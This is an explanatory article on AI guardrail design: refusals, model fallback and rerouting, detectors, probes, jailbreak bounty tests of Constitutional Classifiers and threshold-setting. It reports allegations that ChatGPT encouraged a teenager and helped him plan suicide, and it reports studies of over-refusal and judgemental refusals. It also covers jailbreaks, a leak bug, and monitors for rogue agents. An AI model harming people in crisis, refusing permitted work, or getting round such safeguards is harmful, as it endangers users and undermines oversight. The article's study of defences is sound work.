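Models rarely give partial answers unless developers train them to. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models gave partial answers less often than they used other kinds of refusal. They also found that six models that score answers, including some that developers use to train other models, often ranked partial answers last.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what models write when they decline. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses in three layers. The first layer records whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. For answers that did not comply, the second records the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or ethics. The third covers the wording, such as whether the model apologised, expressed concern, criticised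 the request or suggested something else.

The models declined 77% of the time and complied in part only 4% of the time. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited policy. Li and colleagues argue that ethical reasons put the blame on the user, while policy reasons put it on the system. However, their ethical category includes any refusal that cites harm or illegality, even one that simply warns that something could injure people, so the 70% doesn't measure how often models scold users.

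More worryingly, about 40% of the models' refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong, even though the models were more sympathetic here than in any other category. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, because people who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed. Sympathy can also come across as an accusation. Some models responded to violent requests by suggesting that the user seek help for urges to hurt people, which might insult someone who is writing crime fiction.

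OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Li and colleagues studied only the text of the refusals, so it is unknown whether users mind the change. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the text, and its labels for whether a refusal was critical matched the human labels in 91% of the cases they checked.

When a classifier blocks a request, the main model might not write the refusal. In 2% of cases in this study, the user would have received only an error from a safety filter. A developer who uses such a filter to catch self-harm requests has to write a suitable message in advance, and a person in danger, a worried friend and a nurse will all receive the same text.

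### Falling back to a weaker model

Switching to another model lets a developer give a complete answer to a user whose request is flagged. Claude Fable's fallback is the best-documented example. In Anthropic's own apps, it works as follows.

1. If a classifier flags a request, Claude runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation. Opus 5 answers requests about biology and chemistry, and a narrow set about developing frontier AI models. Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity.
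2. The user sees a notice explaining the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
3. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.
4. Opus has its own safeguards, which may block the request too.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic makes an exception for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which it blocks with no fallback.

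A fallback sends a flagged request to a weaker model. If Opus 5 answers instead of Fable, a biologist and someone trying to build a weapon both get a less capable model. This only works if the weaker model is safe enough to answer the same question, so the developer has to choose the replacement separately for each harm. When Fable launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 handled every fallback. Anthropic has since moved flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

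Sometimes a classifier acts when Fable is partway through an answer. If the developer has set up automatic fallback in Anthropic's programming interface, the system keeps the text Fable has already written, marks the boundary, and has Opus continue from there (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The reader gets an unbroken answer, but switching models does not remove any dangerous detail that Fable wrote before the classifier acted.

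Businesses that build products on Fable have to turn on the fallback themselves, and at launch they had to do so for every request. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers can easily omit the setting from a feature such as a retry button, and the user then gets a refusal where the rest of the product would have switched models. In a program that runs several AI agents, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to Opus, so two models of different ability may work on one project. The developer has to check the usage record to be sure which model answered, so users may not know about a switch unless the business tells them.

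### Switching to a more careful model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, set out a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which take longer to think before they answer. A weaker model would not help someone who is thinking about suicide, and OpenAI expected a reasoning model to be more careful. Its tests had found that reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

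By late September, OpenAI was testing the system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router chose a model separately for each message and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, whereas Fable shows a notice automatically.

In early October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, one of its fast models, and began sending it the sensitive parts of conversations, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* reports that, according to OpenAI, Instant now handled these questions as well as the reasoning model. People in distress could then get a careful answer without waiting for the slower reasoning model.

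Deciding message by message limits the effect of a mistake. If the router misreads a joke, the user loses their chosen model for one answer, while a Fable user flagged by mistake stays on Opus until they switch back. But someone in danger may also send messages that look ordinary. If a person describes wanting to die and then asks a practical question, a router that considers only the second message would return them to the original model while they may still be in danger.

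OpenAI addressed part of this problem with safety summaries, which it described in May 2026. A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They let ChatGPT respond cautiously to a question that would look harmless in a new conversation. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It is hard to tell from these figures how much safer users are, because a 50% improvement could mean that safe answers rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

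The summaries can also be wrong. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary may affect more than one answer, because ChatGPT can carry it into later conversations.

### Flags without an adequate response: Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI announced its rerouting plan a week after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine was a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family claims that the guardrail detected the danger and that OpenAI did not act on it. The figures below come from the family's *First Amended Complaint*, and no court has tested them yet.

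The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the family, OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, redirected their son to safety resources or flagged messages for human review, but its systems never stopped a conversation. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted text.

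OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

The case is still open. The court order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One question in dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to strict product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

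Both sides' counts could be accurate. If so, ChatGPT repeatedly offered crisis help as the warning signs increased, and the design question is whether a stronger intervention should have followed. The number of referrals isn't enough to answer that, because it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in its other answers. The Raines allege that some of those answers encouraged their son and helped him plan his death.

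The family emphasises the stronger response, which is to end the conversation. That would have prevented further harmful answers, but it can leave a person alone in a crisis. Staying in the conversation is better only if the answers remain safe. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

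A developer could instead make the response stronger as flags accumulate. The first flag might bring up a crisis line, several might move the conversation to a more careful model, and repeated high scores might alert a human reviewer. OpenAI's September 2025 plan included notifying parents who had linked their account to their teenager's if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. Such an alert could save a life, but a false alarm could expose something private and make the teenager less willing to confide in anyone. Before choosing how many flags should trigger an alert, a developer would need to know how many users reach that number without being in danger. The complaint's figures can't be used to estimate this because they describe only one user.

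Counting flags over time would also protect against a miss on a single message. The Raines allege that the last image their son uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that when its systems fail to block content they should, the classifier has usually underestimated its severity, and that the company is adjusting its thresholds. A lower threshold might catch more such messages, but it would have made no difference to the 23 that allegedly scored above 90%, because the system had already flagged them.

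## Building the detector

A guardrail can respond only to what its detector flags. Developers can choose from five main detector designs. Many systems combine two or more, because the designs that are cheaper to run can be used on all the traffic, while the more expensive ones are more accurate on difficult cases.

| Design | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or simple rule | Exact phrases, known files, account data | Ignores context |
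| Small trained classifier | Heavy traffic under a stable policy, with thousands of labelled examples | A new policy means new labels and retraining |
| Guard model with a fixed taxonomy | A chatbot whose rules resemble the model's built-in categories | Adapts poorly to other policies |
| Guard model that reads a policy at run time | New or changing rules, few examples | Slow and costly, and may not apply the policy as written |
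| Probe on the main model's activations | Checking every token of a model the developer runs itself | Needs access to the model's internals, and retraining for each model |

### Word lists and small classifiers

Word lists are fast and predictable. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends simple rules for clear-cut cases such as keyword matches, but warns that they handle satire and coded language poorly. Ordinary figures of speech also cause errors. A list that includes "kill" will flag a sales team's plan to "kill it in the market", but removing the word would let some threats through.

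A small classifier learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. As OpenAI points out, it is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the developer later decides to allow violence in fiction, someone has to relabel the examples and train the classifier again. Labelling and training can be worthwhile for a common harm whose definition will rarely change.

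### Guard models and the policies they read

A guard model trained on a fixed set of harm categories may not adapt well when a developer gives it different ones. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 2.7% harmful. Llama Guard 4, using its own categories, flagged 11.5% and scored an F1 of 0.14. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, its F1 rose to 0.24, but the general-purpose Llama model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

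The test put Llama Guard at a disadvantage because Meta trained it to judge conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The random sample also contained only about 27 harmful posts, so a few different verdicts would change the scores noticeably. But on a separate set of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, Llama Guard flagged 15% and the general-purpose model flagged 2%. The researchers considered none of these posts harmful. Training on one set of categories seems to have made Llama Guard worse at applying another.

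OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the developer's own policy and returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and short examples of borderline cases. Writers should avoid words such as "generally" and state which rule takes priority when two conflict. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, and that adding more policies to the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

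A more detailed policy can make a detector more accurate. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's policy in stages, starting with a short description of each label. Adding detailed rules about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Replacing the detailed rules with examples of past decisions worked about as well for the best model, Gemini 3.5, but cost almost three times as much because the model had to process the examples with every post.

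A model that accepts a written policy doesn't necessarily apply it correctly. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* takes a policy in plain language and returns a single score. In the Bluesky test, it caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the random sample, so only 7% of its flags were correct. A stricter threshold might have removed some of the false positives. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a related problem in image guard models, which often recognise risky content but do not reliably change their verdicts when the policy changes. Developers can check for this by testing a model on the same content under two policies that require different verdicts.

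Reading and reasoning also take time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and needs a high-end data-centre processor. Some newer models reason only when necessary. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) offers a quick verdict or a reasoned one. *SingGuard* (2026) adds a hybrid mode, in which the model first gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, then reasons about the case only if it is not confident.

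### Probes inside the model

A probe can check every token at almost no extra cost, because the main model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives each token a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant b to get a raw score z. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns that score into a probability.

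*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so the researchers smooth the raw scores by averaging each one with those of the previous 15 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 6. Without smoothing, the probability of harm at that token is 99.8%. The average of the 16 scores is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3%. If the scores stay high, the average rises and the probe flags the answer after a short delay. For example, if the scores jump from −4 to 3 and stay there, the probability is still only 38% after eight tokens. In live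 use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

Training a probe for live use is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is its smoothed score and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with little penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

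Long prompts are difficult for probes that combine their token scores into one verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe of this kind caught every harmful request in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

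The researchers' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job. The research informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

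Probes also need engineering work that external classifiers do not. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that checking every token is practical only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the main model.

### From a written policy to training examples

Training a detector requires examples, and few developers have thousands of real requests for help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used language models to write the examples.

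1. The researchers write a constitution with harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless ones include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.
2. A model without safety training writes requests that span these categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
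4. Further models translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples so that the classifier does not learn one style of writing. They also imitate known types of attack to produce harder cases.
5. The researchers add ordinary harmless material, which they collected from contractors rather than users, and train the classifier on the whole set.

The content to allow includes some harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as creating a phishing scam or a fake ID. Including them teaches the classifier to detect chemical weapons content rather than wrongdoing in general. Other safeguards handle the other harms.

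Harmless examples are most useful when they resemble harmful ones. If every training example that mentions an accelerant is about arson, a classifier may learn to flag the word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the start-up Astroware AI, describes a way to prevent this. For each kind of harmful request, a model writes a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For an arson request, the counterpart might be a request from a fire investigator. Of the 1.26 million training examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are everyday requests.

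Synthetic requests also tend to be tidier than real ones. Astroware therefore has its model imitate the length and tone of real prompts, and gives both twins the same style so that it doesn't reveal the label. The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.91 on seven public tests, ahead of guard models with up to 27 billion. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Some of the prompts Astroware's model imitated came from the training portions of public benchmarks, so these tests may resemble HaloGuard's training data more than real traffic would.

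Sharma and colleagues warn against harmless training examples too close to the boundary, because they can make the data noisy. This warning and Astroware's approach can both be right, though they appear to conflict. A borderline example helps the detector learn a useful distinction only if its label is correct, and labels are least reliable at the boundary.

### Where people label the examples

Synthetic data reduces the need for human labels but does not remove it. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. At Google, cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled short attack requests and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, while models generated many of the longer examples.

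People label clear cases much more consistently than difficult ones. Two of the researchers in the Bluesky study labelled all 4,000 posts in its four sets, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two researchers then judged which of two AI models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.27. The researchers were not professional moderators, who might have done better. Still, adding more labels won't help much with such posts unless the policy also becomes clearer.

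Labels can also come from another classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the scores of a larger classifier rather than on labels of harmful or harmless. The two methods gave similar results, but a probe trained on another model's scores can reproduce that model's mistakes.

### How much of the conversation the detector reads

A detector that reads only the request, as HaloGuard and Google's probes do, can act before the main model does any work. But it has to predict whether the answer will be harmful, and the main model might have refused anyway.

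A classifier that reads only the answer doesn't have to guess from the request whether the answer will be harmful, and it can catch harmful content however the user asked for it. But an answer may make little sense without the request. For example, "Yes, double the amount" could be about flour or a drug. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together, so it can interpret such sentences more easily. It also costs more to run if the developer uses a larger model to read every answer as it appears.

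Some harmful intentions emerge only over several turns. A detector that reads the whole conversation can detect them, but it has more chances to mistake a legitimate discussion for an attack. Google's researchers trained their probes on security conversations that developed in the same gradual way as the harmful ones but never became malicious. Their preferred probe still flagged 11% of such conversations in testing. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, training ChatGPT to use earlier context improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

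OpenAI's safety summaries extend this to earlier conversations. The summaries are shorter than full transcripts, so they take less computing to read and keep less of what the user wrote. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include, and how long ChatGPT should use the summary. In internal tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary answers noticeably worse, although the average could hide bad experiences for the few people whose summaries are wrong.

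For now, the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, where they would have to work differently. In cybersecurity, for example, a professional who tests companies' defences asks alarming questions every day, so notes about earlier requests could make each new one look more suspicious.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

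Anthropic combined these choices in its Constitutional Classifiers. It designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. The January 2025 version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. At each token, the second classifier predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the score crossed a threshold. In a test on about 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, 1.17% included harmful information before the system stopped them.

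Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions. The first was a prototype that Anthropic offered people up to $15,000 to defeat. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have released it in that form.

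The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless categories and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In a test on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, it blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Most of that increase came from processing requests, which averaged about 19,000 tokens, compared with 600 for answers.

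The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the 0.38-point increase. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.7% of traffic, more than four times the 0.38-point figure. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people later found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme.

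The system can also fail to stop an answer that the classifier has correctly flagged. During the prototype's test, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered the fault.

### Exchange classifiers and the cascade

Later testing exposed weaknesses in judging requests and answers separately. In the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared an implementation of the older design with three newer ones. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk failure when one method produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

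| System | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

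The exchange classifier had half the failure rate of the older system, but the comparison rests on only 2 failures against 13. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, and the 15 failures were spread at random in proportion to the number of queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about one time in four. The equivalent chance for the final system, which had one failure against the older system's 13, is about one in seven. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through the programme, and the systems protected different Claude models. The steady fall in the failure rate is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that each new design was safer than the last.

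The savings in computing are much clearer. Running the exchange classifier on everything took 50% more computing than the older design, so Anthropic added a classifier that needs less computing in front of it. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first classifier screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to the more accurate exchange classifier, which makes the decision.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Halving the share of traffic the first stage passes on would reduce the total only to 0.38, so a developer who wants a much larger saving has to reduce the first stage's own compute. The full reduction from 150 to 27.8 in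 the table also reflects newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold.

A cascade can catch only the harmful exchanges that its first stage flags. If the first stage catches 95% of them and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The first stage therefore needs high recall, but it can tolerate many false positives because a flag only triggers another check. OpenAI's two-tier monitor starts with small, high-recall classifiers for the same reason.

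### Adding the probe

Anthropic's final design used a probe as the first stage, which added almost no compute. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, so the system used about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on all traffic. The earlier cascade used 43%, roughly eight times as much, which matches the eightfold reduction that Anthropic measured.

The system combines the two raw scores for the traffic it passes on, weighting the probe's at 55% and the external classifier's at 45%. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's and the classifier's mistakes being more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers. But the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which could matter to the researchers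 who send them.

Google's cascade also puts a probe before a language model, but uses two thresholds. Requests with low scores pass, those with high scores are treated as harmful, and only those in between go to the language model. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors was within the margin of uncertainty. Letting the probe block requests by itself saves money, but harmless requests that score high are then blocked without a second check.

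Anthropic reports that its final system uses 40 times less compute than its exchange classifier. The system uses about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers, which is probably the more useful comparison. If that older pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system would add less than 1%.

The fall in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in 2026, compares two different measurements. The first is the rise in refusals that the chemical-weapons classifiers caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic obtained the second from a month of shadow deployment, in which the new system classified live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic's implementation of the older design had already refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the apparent improvement came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe.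 The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its 0.05% is also a flag rate, which counts both correct and mistaken refusals, so it doesn't show how many of the people the system would have blocked had asked for anything harmful.

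## Setting the threshold

The share of a guardrail's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful messages are, how well the detector separates them from harmless ones, and where the developer sets the threshold. When harmful messages are rare, most of the flags can be wrong even if the detector is good.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles one million messages, of which 0.05% are harmful. OpenAI estimated that the same share of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. A detector with 90% recall catches 450 of the 500 harmful messages and misses 50. It also flags some of the 999,500 harmless ones. The table shows the results at three false positive rates.

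| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

In the first row, the detector judges 99% of harmless messages and 90% of harmful ones correctly, yet about 24 of every 25 flags are wrong. There are 1,999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so 1% of the harmless messages is a much larger number than 90% of the harmful ones. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. For a base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F:

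precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Most flags are therefore correct only if the false positive rate is below roughly the base rate times the recall, which here is 0.045%.

The same detector has much higher precision where harm is more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful behaviour by AI models, assumes a base rate of 8%. It takes this figure from studies of malicious user queries and acknowledges that the figure is only a proxy. At 8%, the detector in the first row would have a precision of 89%.

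Precision therefore means little without the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that watch for AI agents going rogue, on a set in which 8.1% of the runs were rogue. A language model judge caught 95.4% of those runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If the base rate were 0.05%, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct. A simpler pattern-matching monitor caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so 91% of its alerts were false even at the 8.1% base rate.

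### What moving the threshold does

The table holds recall at 90% to isolate the effect of false positives. In practice, a developer usually reduces false positives by raising the threshold, which also lets more harmful messages through.

Limiting false flags can remove most of a guard's recall. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were very close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its recall. In the example above, a guard whose recall fell from 90% to 9% would catch 45 harmful messages and still produce 9,995 false flags.

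Other guard models seem to have no threshold at all because they answer with a word. *What Can Be Enforced?* used Llama Guard 3 this way, which is why it reported a single pair of error rates for each test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable guardrail platform, recovers an adjustable score from the numbers behind the word. Before a guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw score z for each, and the platform converts these into a probability:

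p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

If the raw score for "safe" is 1 higher than the raw score for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is 27%. The model would write "safe", but a guardrail with a 20% threshold would still act.

Developers can set the threshold with a formula, but the formula has a value judgement built into it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two such methods. One maximises the Youden index, which adds the share of harmful cases caught to the share of harmless cases let through. The index gives equal weight to one percentage point of recall and one percentage point of false positives. In the million messages above, one point of recall is 5 harmful messages, while one point of false positives is 9,995 harmless ones. Using the index there therefore treats a miss as 1,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

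The other method chooses the highest threshold that still catches every harmful example in a dataset. Its guarantee covers only those examples, and a single unusual or mislabelled one can lower the threshold for all users.

### The cost rule

It is better to state the costs openly and work out the threshold from them. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless message and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. If a message has probability p of being harmful, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the action is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

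p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 100. The earlier figure of 1 in 21 for refusals came from the same rule, with a ratio of 20.

A milder response lowers the threshold. If a false alarm is only a fifth as bad when the system falls back to another model instead of refusing, the threshold drops to 0.2/99.2, or about 0.2%. This assumes that the fallback prevents as much harm as a refusal would. If it prevents only half as much, the threshold is about 0.4%.

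Under this rule, a guardrail can work properly even when most of its flags are wrong. With a threshold of 1%, a message scoring just above it is harmless about 99 times out of 100, and the guardrail should still act on it. Low precision shows that a threshold is badly set only if the harm from missed messages is too small to justify that many false flags.

Developers can apply the same reasoning to a whole guardrail without knowing the probability for any single message. Suppose a strict setting has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a lenient one has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the million messages, the strict setting catches 150 more harmful messages and wrongly flags about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 60 more false alarms for each extra catch. The strict setting is the better choice if a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

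*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of models used as content moderators, compares models with a formula of this kind:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The best guard model changed with both π and λ, so a developer who picks one from a leaderboard with a single ranking accepts someone else's values for π and λ.

### When the rule breaks down

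The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 1% of the messages that score 1% are harmful. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an error of 4.3% for a guard model that gives only a label. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number, reduced it to 1.5%.

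These results are good by the usual standard but not precise enough for thresholds this low. An average error of 1.5% is larger than a threshold of 1%, and it is a poor guide to the error near that threshold, because most of it could come from messages with other scores. *Safety-Flag* adds that temperature scaling makes thresholds easier to interpret without changing which cases a model gets wrong at its original cut-off. The developer still needs a model that separates harmful from harmless messages.

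Calibration also fails when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a test set that is half harmful, then uses it on traffic that is 0.05% harmful. Even if the messages are otherwise similar, a message that scores 99% has only about a 4.7% chance of being harmful. To act at a true probability of 1%, the developer would have to set the threshold at a score of about 95%. A threshold of 1% would flag a huge number of harmless messages.

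The rule also requires that the harms from each kind of error be comparable. Comparing them is hard even when both errors affect the same kind of person, as with a needless crisis message and a missed warning sign. It is harder when a guardrail blocks a biologist to prevent a possible epidemic, because the person harmed by the block is not among those it protects.

The rule is even harder to apply to catastrophic harms, because the right threshold depends mostly on what fraction of missed messages would lead to a catastrophe, and nobody knows that fraction. Suppose a developer considers an epidemic as bad as a billion needless blocks. If every missed message led to an epidemic, the threshold would be one in a billion, and almost any message about biology would exceed it. No developer could check whether scores are calibrated at that level, because that would take billions of labelled messages.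 But most messages that break a biology policy would not lead to an epidemic even if the guardrail missed them. If one in a million would, a miss would be as bad as 1,000 needless blocks on average, and the threshold would be about 0.1%.

Some developers set a limit on false positives, such as blocking no more than 0.1% of harmless messages, and accept whatever recall results. A limit is easier to agree on and to check than an explicit weighting of misses against false positives. Choosing it still involves weighing the two, because someone has to decide not to block more harmless messages in order to catch more harmful ones.

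### From requests to sessions

A budget set per request can look much larger to users, who make many requests in one sitting. If a guardrail flags each request with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is:

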